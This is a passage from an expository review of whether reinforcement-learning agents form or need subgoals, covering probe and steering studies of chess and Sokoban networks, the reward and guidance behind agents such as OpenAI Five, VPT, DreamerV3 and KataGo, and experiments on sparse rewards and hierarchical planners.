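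If we draw the predicted directions as arrows on the board, they usually join up into routes from the boxes to the targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes form as the network ran through its layers. The network extended some routes forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, it first marked a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. In others, it reassigned a box to a different target. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows became better predictions of what it would do.

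Bush and colleagues then changed the arrows. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. They made another 200 in which the agent could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They altered its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these changes with similar changes based on random probes.

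| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results for the random probes varied greatly from probe to probe, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the represented route usually made the agent follow the new one.

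In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its routes. The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the routes directly from individual channels, without a probe. For example, a channel might have high values wherever the agent is going to push a box to the right.

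Researchers classified 59 of the network's channels as carrying routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing the stored contents of a random 37 route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

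The network builds a route by copying high values from one square to the next, forward from a box in the direction of the push and backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another can take its place. If two routes for a box remain, the one with higher values suppresses the other. To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that do the copying by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a level on a 40 × 40 board.

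The team compares the channels to a value function, because high values mark good moves and low values mark bad ones. But the values do not fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent receives a small penalty for every step. The agent usually prefers the shorter route because it connects the box to the target first. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others they had trained independently. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

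### Is a step in a plan a subgoal?

A represented future move is a step in a plan, but it need not be a subgoal. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the future move Leela has to find is checkmate, the final goal. A chess player might say that the point of the sacrifice is to lure the pawn away, which would be a subgoal. The experiments show that Leela uses information about the square where the rook will land, but not whether it also encodes the pawn's absence as something to bring about.

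The Sokoban networks come closer. When one of them builds a route backward from a target, it marks the square beside the target as one for a box to pass through, even though it hasn't yet found a way to get a box there. The General Problem Solver worked backward in much the same way. Experiments with altered routes show that the network also uses these marks to choose its actions, so the marks count as internally represented subgoals in a broad sense.

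However, the network marks every square on the route in the same way, and many of these squares are like the one-step subgoals that Korf dismissed. A person solving the puzzle would probably think "first I have to get this box out of the doorway", but neither study shows that the network singles out a subgoal like this.

The first behavioural test blocks the usual route to an intermediate state, and the second makes that state useless. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent planning in levels where walls appear, which comes close to the first test. They also give examples where walls disappear, and an agent that gives up a detour when this happens does something like what the second test requires. But these examples were selected, so we can't estimate from them how often the agent would pass. A stricter version of the second test could use levels in which the agent has to push one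 box aside to free another. Researchers would then open a different way round and count how often the agent still moved the first box.

In the altered chess positions, Leela stops preferring a move when a small change removes the reason for it, which resembles the second test. We can't use these positions to measure how reliably Leela abandons a move that has become useless, because Jenner and colleagues selected changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice and little effect on the weaker network's. They needed such changes for activation patching.

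### Subgoals that the experimenters knew in advance

Subgoals are hard to find in chess or Sokoban partly because nobody has a list of the ones a network ought to have. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues avoided this problem in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) by building tasks from known subgoals. In one, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid has to visit coloured squares in a certain order, and each subgoal is to visit a particular pair of colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot has to visit single colours while also controlling its eight joints.

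They recorded expert agents doing these tasks and trained networks to predict each next action, much as language models learn to predict the next word. They also trained the networks to predict what the expert would see next, but gave them no rewards or subgoal labels. On the grid, probes could identify the expert's current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Guessing among the four possible subgoals would give roughly 25%. The task is hard partly because an expert's first few steps may fit several destinations, and the probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert approached it.

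The team then tried to set the subgoal themselves. They trained a separate controller for each one, which changes the activations at a chosen layer:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activations and U is a matrix of learned weights for that subgoal. Adding a controller near the middle of the network worked best. By switching on the controllers in the right order, Kobayashi and colleagues got the networks to complete sequences that were longer than any in training and that combined the subgoals in new orders, without having to retrain the networks.

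People still had to label the subgoals and choose the controllers. The team therefore trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers and decide when to switch between them. It had no labels, but it could see each whole recording, including what happened later. Its switches almost perfectly matched the moments when the experts changed subgoal. The controllers it generated were less reliable. In one test with the robot, the team took a controller that had previously led to a certain colour and switched it on partway through a new attempt. This raised the chance of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%.

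Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses among these controllers without seeing the future, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward only when it completed the whole sequence, which on the grid meant visiting twelve squares in order. Internal reinforcement learning achieved a high success rate on both tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the network's choice of single actions, did not learn within a million attempts because random choices succeeded only about once in a million attempts. The other methods they tried also failed to learn within that limit. A version of internal reinforcement learning that had to choose a new controller at every step had some early successes but failed to build on them.

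This is strong evidence that subgoals can help when rewards are rare, but the conditions favoured them because the new tasks consisted entirely of subgoals from the training data. The trained system is also hierarchical, with one level choosing controllers and another running them, so its success does not show that a flat agent would develop subgoals for its own use.

The subgoals originated with people, who specified them for the experts that produced the training data. On the grid, the experts followed the shortest routes through the required colours. The robot's expert was told which way to go next and received extra reward for moving in that direction. The training data had no labels, but the networks learned to recognise the subgoals because doing so helped them predict the next action. The same may be true of language models, which learn from text by people with goals of their own and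 show some signs of planning ahead.

The second behavioural test is also hard to apply to these tasks. The whole task is to visit the colours in order, so each visit is part of the final goal as well as a step towards it. The experimenters could not make a visit useless without changing the goal.

### What probes can miss

Finding information in a network with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Cruz found information about the opponent's future moves in Leela's activations, but patching gave no clear evidence that Leela relied on it to choose its own move. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had drawn partly on channels that only correlated with the agent's route. Using such a probe to redirect the agent's own movement worked in 21% of cases, while changing the route channels directly worked in 53%.

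An unsuccessful probe is even harder to interpret. Most of the probes in these studies are linear, so they can detect a concept only if it corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. Suppose that a network has two activations, each either 1 or −1, which are equal when it is pursuing the key and different when it is not. Together the activations determine whether the network is pursuing the key, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two cases. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which also assumes that concepts are linear, may miss such concepts.

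Researchers also have to guess what to look for. If Bush and colleagues had probed only for the number of boxes still to be moved, they would not have found the routes. A network may also use a subgoal only in certain situations, just as Leela uses some of its attention heads mainly in certain kinds of position. An average over all positions could hide such a subgoal.

The human concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested in AlphaZero describe the position on the board. A probe for king safety can show that the network encodes how safe the king is now. To test whether it also encodes a safer king as an aim, researchers would need examples of positions where it has that aim and positions where it does not, and nobody can label those just by looking at the board.

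## Were the well-known end-to-end agents trained without intermediate goals?

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of its own games. People who doubt that capable agents need subgoals often cite other systems too, most of which use a single network to turn observations into actions. Many of these had more help than AlphaZero.

OpenAI Five plays the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents play a team shooting game. VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 look for diamonds in Minecraft. KataGo plays Go with a search like AlphaZero's, and Google DeepMind's chess transformer picks moves without a search tree.

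| Agent | Reward in training | Human data | Other guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Winning, plus gold, towers and much else | Only to vary the items bought in training | Scripts for buying items and upgrading abilities | Beat the world champions in 2019 |
| Capture the Flag agents | Winning, plus internal rewards that evolved during training | None | None | Won more often than strong human players |
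| VPT | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | 70,000 hours of video | None | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | Twelve items, ending with a diamond | None | An input showing which items it has already had | Diamond in 0.4% of episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | Success at each of 20 tasks | 2,541 hours of recorded play | A sequence of tasks to follow during the test | Diamond in 0.7% of one-hour episodes |
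| KataGo | Result of the game | None | Extra predictions, such as who will own each point | Strongest public Go program in 2022 |
| Searchless chess | None | Positions from 10 million human games | Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move | Rating of 2895 against people on Lichess |

Designers' ideas about intermediate goals can enter training through the reward, demonstrations, or auxiliary targets, which are extra quantities the network has to predict. Designers also gave OpenAI Five and Dreamer 4 some intermediate goals directly, during play.

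### Rewards along the way

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they wanted the agent to win but also rewarded it for many other things that players generally consider good. Members of the project team drew up the list of rewards at the start, using their knowledge of the game. Each of the five heroes (the characters the agent controls) received 5 points if its side won and 6 if it destroyed one of the enemy's barracks. A hero also gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, lost 1 for dying, and lost 0.15 for every second it spent in the wrong part of the map.

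These numbers make a barracks look more valuable than victory, but the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that shrinks during the game:

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

Here T is the time since the game began. After thirty minutes, the factor is 0.216 and a barracks is worth about 1.3 points.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they rewarded the agent only for the result. It learned much more slowly than with the usual rewards but still reached a skill rating of 155. On that scale, a random player has 0, a handwritten program that can beat beginners has about 100, and the version that beat the world champions has 254. So the agent did not need the intermediate rewards to learn to play reasonably well. The experiment was too small to show whether an agent could have become champion without them.

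The team also had to change the discount for this run. Under the usual setting, a reward three minutes away counted for a little over a third of its full value, and a win 45 minutes away counted for less than a millionth. With that discount, an agent rewarded only for the result would have had almost no incentive to do anything useful early in the game.

Scripts handled some intermediate goals, with no learning involved. One script bought each hero's main items in a fixed order, and another chose which abilities to improve. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could eventually have done better without these scripts, but they saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman. The agent beat the world champions by two games to none and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, using 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

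The Capture the Flag agents had intermediate rewards that people did not tune by hand. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports that each agent in a population learned its own internal rewards to add to the reward for winning. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learned to maximise its internal rewards while an evolutionary process replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, changing the copies' internal rewards too. An agent might, for example, come to reward itself for capturing a flag.

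This is a good example of a training process that learns which intermediate events to reward. It suggests that such rewards are useful rather than that agents can do without them. The agents also used a design that works at more than one timescale, so they are not clear examples of flat agents.

### Three ways to a diamond

A Minecraft player starts in a randomly generated world with no tools. To get a diamond, the player chops wood to make a wooden pickaxe, uses it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and then mines and smelts iron for an iron pickaxe, which can break diamond ore. This takes an experienced player about twenty minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Even getting the first log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. An agent that pressed the button at random, with 50% probability at each step, would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

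In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) overcame this with demonstrations. They paid people to play while recording their keypresses, then trained a network to infer the keypresses from video alone. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with keypresses, and a second network learned from them to imitate the players. Nobody marked any part of the videos as "getting wood", but the players were getting wood as a step towards other goals, and the second network learned to get it too.

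Baker and colleagues then improved this network with reinforcement learning. They chose which items to reward by working backwards from a diamond pickaxe to the three diamonds and two sticks needed to make it, then to the iron pickaxe needed to mine the diamonds, and so on down to logs. The General Problem Solver found its subgoals in the same way, but here people did the reasoning before training began.

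With both kinds of help, the agent mined diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same task succeeded in 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively. An agent that started from random weights, with the item rewards but no videos, received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The videos also mattered after the first stage of training. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting too far from the imitating network, the agent learned to obtain only the first four items, probably because it forgot later skills before it could use them.

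They credit this kind of penalty to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar also began by imitating recorded human games, so its skill comes partly from human plans.

DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without any human recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave it one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items in an episode, from a log to a diamond. One of its inputs showed which items it had already obtained. Its task was also easier because it could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu.

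DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences imagined by a learned world model. Each sequence covers about fifteen actions, less than a second of play, so the agent relies on a value function for everything further ahead. When it plays, it chooses actions without searching. The item rewards made the task easier to learn, but it was still hard. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, though by the end the agents were getting one in only 0.4% of episodes. Three other algorithms never found any, though some got as far as the iron pickaxe.

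Dreamer 4 depends more directly on intermediate goals. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it entirely on recordings, without letting it practise in the game. They used events in the recordings to label 20 tasks, and trained the agent to do whichever task it was given. During the test, they gave it a fixed sequence of prompts for the intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. One network carries out all the tasks, but people supplied the tasks and their order, so the agent is in effect hierarchical, with a written list as its upper level.

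### Is a reward for an iron pickaxe a subgoal?

One could still argue that DreamerV3 is a counterexample because a milestone reward is not a subgoal. Dreamer 4 is told to work on one task after another, whereas DreamerV3 gets a point for making an iron pickaxe but can skip it if it can earn more reward another way.

The VPT experiment gives this reply some support, because the trained agent clearly did not consistently do everything it was rewarded for. Baker and colleagues rewarded it for collecting up to eight logs, although five were enough to make everything else on the list of rewarded items, because they thought the spare wood would be useful. They also included coal and torches. The agent rarely collected the extra logs, placed the torches or used coal to smelt iron.

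Pursuing each reward separately could even have held the agent back. The fastest way to get stone after making a wooden pickaxe is to dig straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table, which the player needs to make the stone pickaxe. Good players take the table with them, though the reward doesn't indicate that they should.

Still, the agent cannot really skip most of the items. The list is not a perfect set of landmarks, since the agent can find iron in a chest or get sticks by breaking leaves, but it does need an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. If only diamonds were rewarded, it would have to stumble on one before it could learn that the pickaxe was worth making. With the item rewards, it starts learning from its first log. The designers have supplied the information that, according to the classical argument, makes a long task manageable.

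The rewards also change the task. DreamerV3 can earn 11 of its 12 points without seeing a diamond, so chopping wood is part of its final goal as well as a step towards the diamond. The open-door test is therefore hard to apply, as it was for the agents that had to visit coloured squares.

I would therefore be wrong to call DreamerV3 hierarchical, and equally wrong to say that nobody gave it intermediate goals.

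Its policy is flat, but its reward contains hand-specified subgoals. Patil and colleagues rewarded their program only for the diamond, but it learned its subgoals from recordings of human players. None of these agents got a diamond without either item rewards or human examples.

### Predicting who owns the board

KataGo learns from games against itself, much as AlphaZero does, but its network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. In Go, a player scores for every point she occupies or surrounds at the end. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo predicts these details because a win or loss summarizes them only crudely. If Black loses narrowly after losing a corner, the ownership targets identify that corner, whereas the result only counts against the game as a whole.

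In experiments, removing these targets made learning noticeably less efficient. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's changes together made it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs. That figure includes other improvements, such as handmade inputs, so it doesn't measure the effect of predicting ownership alone.

The extra predictions play no part in choosing KataGo's moves. They are also weak candidates for subgoals, because owning points at the end of the game is how a player wins. They give the network more information about why it won or lost, but don't direct it toward any particular position along the way. An auxiliary target that predicted whether a group of stones would be safe in twenty moves would be closer to a hand-specified subgoal, because a designer would have chosen an intermediate condition as important.

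### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play chess by copying the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a program that searches. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years.

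They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. The network gives a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and takes the one with the highest average estimate, without working out the opponent's replies.

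The network could not have just memorised its answers, since new games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in that data. It earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs are better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

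They also held a tournament between programs, whose ratings are not comparable with those against people.

| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchless transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
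| Leela, values only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer came closer to its teacher than many people would have expected, but a clear gap remained, and a larger network may or may not close it. Adding layers while holding the number of parameters fixed stopped helping at around 16 layers.

In overwhelmingly winning positions, the program sometimes switched from one winning plan to another because its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, however long it took. It might have a forced checkmate in three moves, start on another that took five, and then switch to a third plan. The corridor agent has the same problem without discounting. A person would settle on one plan and carry it out, so the failure can look like the lack of a subgoal. However, values that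 favoured quicker wins would give the program an incentive to make progress without any lasting subgoal.

Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the best moves when all of the top five seemed almost certain to win. The program that earned the ratings on Lichess therefore used some search. It also had no access to the game's history, so they added a rule to help it avoid accidental draws by repetition.

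The experiment shows that a network can store a great deal of chess skill and play without a search tree, but not how that skill could be produced originally. Stockfish had already done the searching, and its own evaluation network had learned from an earlier version that used human ideas about chess. If intermediate goals such as a safe king helped produce Stockfish's evaluations, the transformer could benefit from them without discovering them itself.

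The transformer's lack of a search tree also doesn't show that it has no subgoals when it plays. It might look ahead within its layers, as Leela sometimes does, or recognise good moves in some other way, and its ratings are compatible with either.

Leela's newer networks are better evidence, because they learn from self-play instead of Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes a transformer with features designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions similar in size to their own model play better and need less computation. The largest version can recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can never break down. A program that searches move by move can struggle with fortresses, because its search never reaches the end of the game.

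*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. BT4 also won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but that is a small test, and the player was well below grandmaster strength. These networks were trained with the help of a tree search, so they show that an agent can play very well without searching, but not that it could have learned to do so without search.

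### The agents that had no such help

AlphaZero and, in board games, MuZero remain clean counterexamples to the claim that designers must supply subgoals. Leela's self-play networks are too, even when they play without search. KataGo also counts if we accept that predicting who will own each point at the end of the game only describes the result in more detail, although its handmade inputs make it a less pure example of learning without human knowledge.

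All of these play two-player board games, where even games between beginners produce a winner often enough to learn from. Outside board games, the nearest case is the version of OpenAI Five that was rewarded only for the result. It learned to outplay a handwritten program that beats beginners, but it presumably still had scripts to buy its items. None of the Minecraft agents is a counterexample of this kind, and a beginner acting at random in Minecraft will almost never see a diamond.

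## Where do flat agents fail, and do subgoals help?

MuZero became superhuman at Go with no reward before the end of the game, yet it scored almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, three Atari games that a human tester could play reasonably well. In each, the player searches a dangerous place for treasure. The table gives average scores from Schrittwieser and colleagues. R2D2 and Ape-X are also flat agents, but they have no search tree or world model.

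| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | R2D2 | Ape-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 2,061 | 2,500 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 1,971 | 1,813 |

Being flat can't be the whole explanation, because R2D2 and Ape-X are both flat and both beat the human tester at Venture. A better clue is the score for random play, which is zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture and negative in Pitfall. A program that starts out playing at random therefore has very little to learn from.

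### No reward to learn from

The most likely cause of the zeros is that MuZero hardly ever found a reward. As long as no game has scored a point, the rewards and search estimates that train its value output are all 0, and the network can match them perfectly by giving every screen a value of 0. The search then finds the same average value for every move, so it visits moves roughly in proportion to the probabilities the policy already gave them. Training the policy to imitate those visits changes almost nothing, and MuZero could continue indefinitely without learning to prefer one room to another.

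More search would not have helped much. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that a classical form of Monte Carlo tree search also scores 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, because there are too many states to explore.

Go-Explore keeps a collection of the states it has reached. It picks one, restores it in the simulator as a player might load a saved game, explores from there, and adds any new states to the collection. Once it finds a high-scoring route, it uses the route as a demonstration to train a policy.

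Restoring saved states saves work because a program that has reached the fourth step by luck can try the fifth without having to reach the fourth by luck again. But Go-Explore has no information about which of its saved states lie on a good route, so it also spends time exploring from useless ones.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points. With some added knowledge of the game, it averaged 666,474, and its best run passed 18 million. With the same kind of knowledge, it averaged 59,494 in Pitfall.

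A state is hardly a subgoal if the program can load it instead of having to reach it. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version that comes closer to using subgoals, in which a policy is given a state to return to and must reach it by playing. This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, beating both human players and earlier programs, though its designers used their knowledge of the games to decide which states it should treat as the same.

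This agent is hierarchical, although the program often picks a target because it is a promising place to explore from, before there is evidence of whether it leads to any reward.

Flat agents can instead use a bonus for reaching states they have rarely seen. Suppose the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which gives 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The value function can then propagate these bonuses before the agent has scored any points. In the corridor with the key, such an agent would soon try cell 0 because it had not been there, even though the bonus has nothing to do with keys.

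According to *Go-Explore*, the best earlier programs with internal rewards of this general kind averaged about 11,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge. That is far below Go-Explore's score but more than twice the human tester's. *Agent57* (2020) describes a flat agent that uses exploration bonuses and outperforms the human benchmark on Atari. The four agents in one of the paper's tables averaged between 1,747 and 2,624 points in Venture.

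When rewards are rare, the agent needs a better way to explore. Returning to chosen states is very effective, but a flat agent can also make progress by seeking out what it has not seen.

### A reward too many steps away

An agent can fail even if its data contains everything it needs. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether flat agents could solve long tasks if they had enough data. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings without practising.

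Three of their four simulated robot tasks also appeared in the tests of Transitive RL: the giant maze and the two button puzzles, with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions.

For each task, scripts generated up to a billion steps of aimless activity, such as moving random cubes and pressing random buttons. Earlier work had typically used about a million steps. Park and colleagues also made the tasks easier in other ways, such as by giving the agents exact measurements instead of camera images.

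Even with a billion steps, none of four standard flat methods solved all four tasks. All of them failed completely with eight cubes, and their success rates on other tasks often levelled off far below 100%. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the way the scripts collected data probably did not cause the failures. Enlarging one method's network by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, improved some results, but the method still did not master the tasks.

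Park and colleagues blame the long horizon. Many of these methods update their estimate of each state's value using their estimate for the next state. If the next state's estimate is wrong, the error carries back to the earlier state, and each step back adds a new error.

One experiment compared two learners on a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One learner updates its values from one step ahead, and the other from 64 steps ahead. In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates for the first learner and about 64 for the second.

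As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell before the other learner's. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, with the largest errors furthest from the goal. Yet both learners came about equally close to the estimates they were trained to match. The one-step learner's errors were small at each step but added up over the length of the lock.

Far from the goal, small errors in an agent's value estimates can send it the wrong way. With γ = 0.999, a state 999 steps away is worth about 0.3681 and a state 1,001 steps away about 0.3673, so an error of 0.001 in either estimate can make the farther state look better.

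Even with perfect value estimates, the policy would still be hard to learn. The right first step through a maze can depend on every wall between the agent and the exit, so a single network has to learn a complicated rule that connects distant goals to immediate actions.

Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. Its upper level learns from the recordings which states tend to follow the current one after a certain number of steps. It generates several of these states and picks the one with the highest value as a subgoal. The lower level has learned by imitation which actions lead to the subgoal. SHARSA also learns its values over several steps at a time, so fewer estimates separate the agent from its goal.

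SHARSA, including a variant with extra selection at the lower level, was the only method with more than trivial success on all four tasks. It did not master all of them, and more data did not always improve its results. The method also assumes that the recorded paths are nearly direct over short stretches, even if they are aimless overall.

The comparisons suggest that subgoals account for only part of the gain. With networks of the same size, a flat agent did substantially better on many tasks when it learned its values from several steps ahead. But with eight cubes, agents struggled to succeed at all without an upper level to set subgoals.

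SHARSA's upper level chooses subgoals by proposing states at a suitable distance, much as Sub-Goal Trees divides a route by its length. Nobody marked milestones such as "the red cube is in place", and the upper level does not look for them. SHARSA is good evidence that intermediate targets make long tasks easier to learn, but those targets need not be the ones a person would pick.

### Scoring a plan by its distance from a picture

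Some flat agents fail at tasks that last only a few seconds. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of a real robot arm that is given a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The flat planner, VJEPA2-AC, tries sequences of actions in a learned world model that turns each camera image into a list of numbers. It picks the sequence whose predicted final list is closest to the list for the goal picture. Unlike MuZero, it has no learned value function.

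The researchers then added an upper level that plans in larger steps and passes its first predicted state to the flat planner as a subgoal. They also tested three end-to-end policies, Octo and two versions of the π model.

| Agent | Form of the goal | Move a cup | Move a box | Use a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat planner | Picture | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Flat planner with subgoals | Picture | 70% | 60% | 70% |
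| Octo | Picture | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π₀-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% | – |
| π₀.₅-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% | – |

The flat planner fails because the arm sometimes has to move away from the goal first. To put a cup on the far side of the table, the hand may have to reach back for it, which makes the scene look less like the picture. An agent that minimises its distance from cell 6 gets stuck at the locked door for the same reason. The planner did succeed with some drawers, but only where a straight push or pull was enough.

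Subgoals can help even though the upper level also scores its plans by their distance from the goal picture. Suppose that a planner in the corridor can look only four steps ahead. The closest it can get to cell 6 in that many steps is cell 4, so it walks to the door. An upper level that moves four steps at a time can reach cell 6 in two moves, but only if the first move ends in cell 2 with the key. If it sets that state as the subgoal, and the four-step planner's measure of distance takes the key into account, the planner will fetch the key.

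A planner that searched single actions over the full eight steps would also find the key. But in a realistic task, a longer search covers many more sequences, and small errors in the world model build up. To predict two seconds ahead, the robot's lower-level model needs up to 16 predictions in a row, while the upper-level model needs one. The lower-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the upper-level model beyond about a second and a half.

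Because the two planners share the same lower-level model and training data, the rise in success from 0% to 70% is good evidence that subgoals helped this planner. It does not show that moving a cup requires a hierarchy, because the best end-to-end policy succeeded in 68% of its attempts, one fewer success in 50 trials than the planner with subgoals.

The π models had advantages, though. They used about 77 times as much training data as the planner with subgoals, and they received their goals in words. Octo, which received its goal as a picture, as the planners did, never moved the cup or the box. The results in the table don't separate the effects of the data, the form of the goal and the design of the agent. Still, the π results show that flatness alone does not explain the flat planner's 0%.

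Subgoals helped more when the goal was farther away. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. When the goal was 25 steps away, subgoals raised success only from 84% to 89%, but at 75 steps they raised it from 17% to 61%. Larger flat planners did not close the gap. In mazes the agents had never seen, both planners solved every short route, but on the longest routes the flat planner succeeded 44% of the time and the planner with subgoals 83%.

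However, agents with subgoals did not always beat flat ones. HIQL, a method that learns values and a policy with subgoals, solved 73% of the medium-length routes, compared with 40% for GCIQL, a similar method without subgoals. The flat planner solved 84%.

### Could a better distance replace the subgoals?

If these planners fail because their measure of distance is misleading, a better measure might help. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test this. It stacks several world models into levels. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and represents the scene in its own, more abstract form.

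In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze using images. It succeeded in 18% of attempts with a flat planner and 73% with a three-level planner, which also used less computation.

The lowest level represents the robot's legs as well as its position. Because the legs move constantly, two states can be far apart in this representation even if the robot is standing in almost the same place. Far from the goal, nearly every state looks equally distant, so the planner has nothing to guide it. The higher levels keep the robot's location but largely drop its leg positions, which are hard to predict far ahead. In the higher levels' representations, the distance to a goal rises gradually along the corridors of the maze, as it would with a good value function.

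Zhang and colleagues then removed the subgoals but kept the better distance measure. The planner still searched over single actions, but it compared the results with the goal using a higher level's representation. In the two-level system, this flat planner succeeded in 31% of attempts, and adding subgoals raised that to 39%. In the three-level system, the best flat planner succeeded in 22% of attempts, compared with 73% with subgoals.

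A better distance can account for much of the gain in one system and very little in another. These figures come from three training runs and 50 test tasks, so the small differences between the flat planners could be partly due to chance, but the gap between 22% and 73% is too large for that.

A further measurement suggests why the subgoals still mattered. Along expert routes, the distance to the next subgoal fell more steadily than the distance to the final goal. On a scale where 1 means that the distance fell at every step, the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00 across four environments, and the final goal between 0.48 and 0.75. Even on a good route, an agent often seems to be getting further from its final goal. Korf's measures of progress for the Rubik's Cube had the same problem in a more extreme form.

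More levels did not always help. In Push-T, the three-level planner performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the recordings were too short. Training the third level required long clips, which left the system with only 58% of the flat planner's data.

### Subgoals that made planning worse

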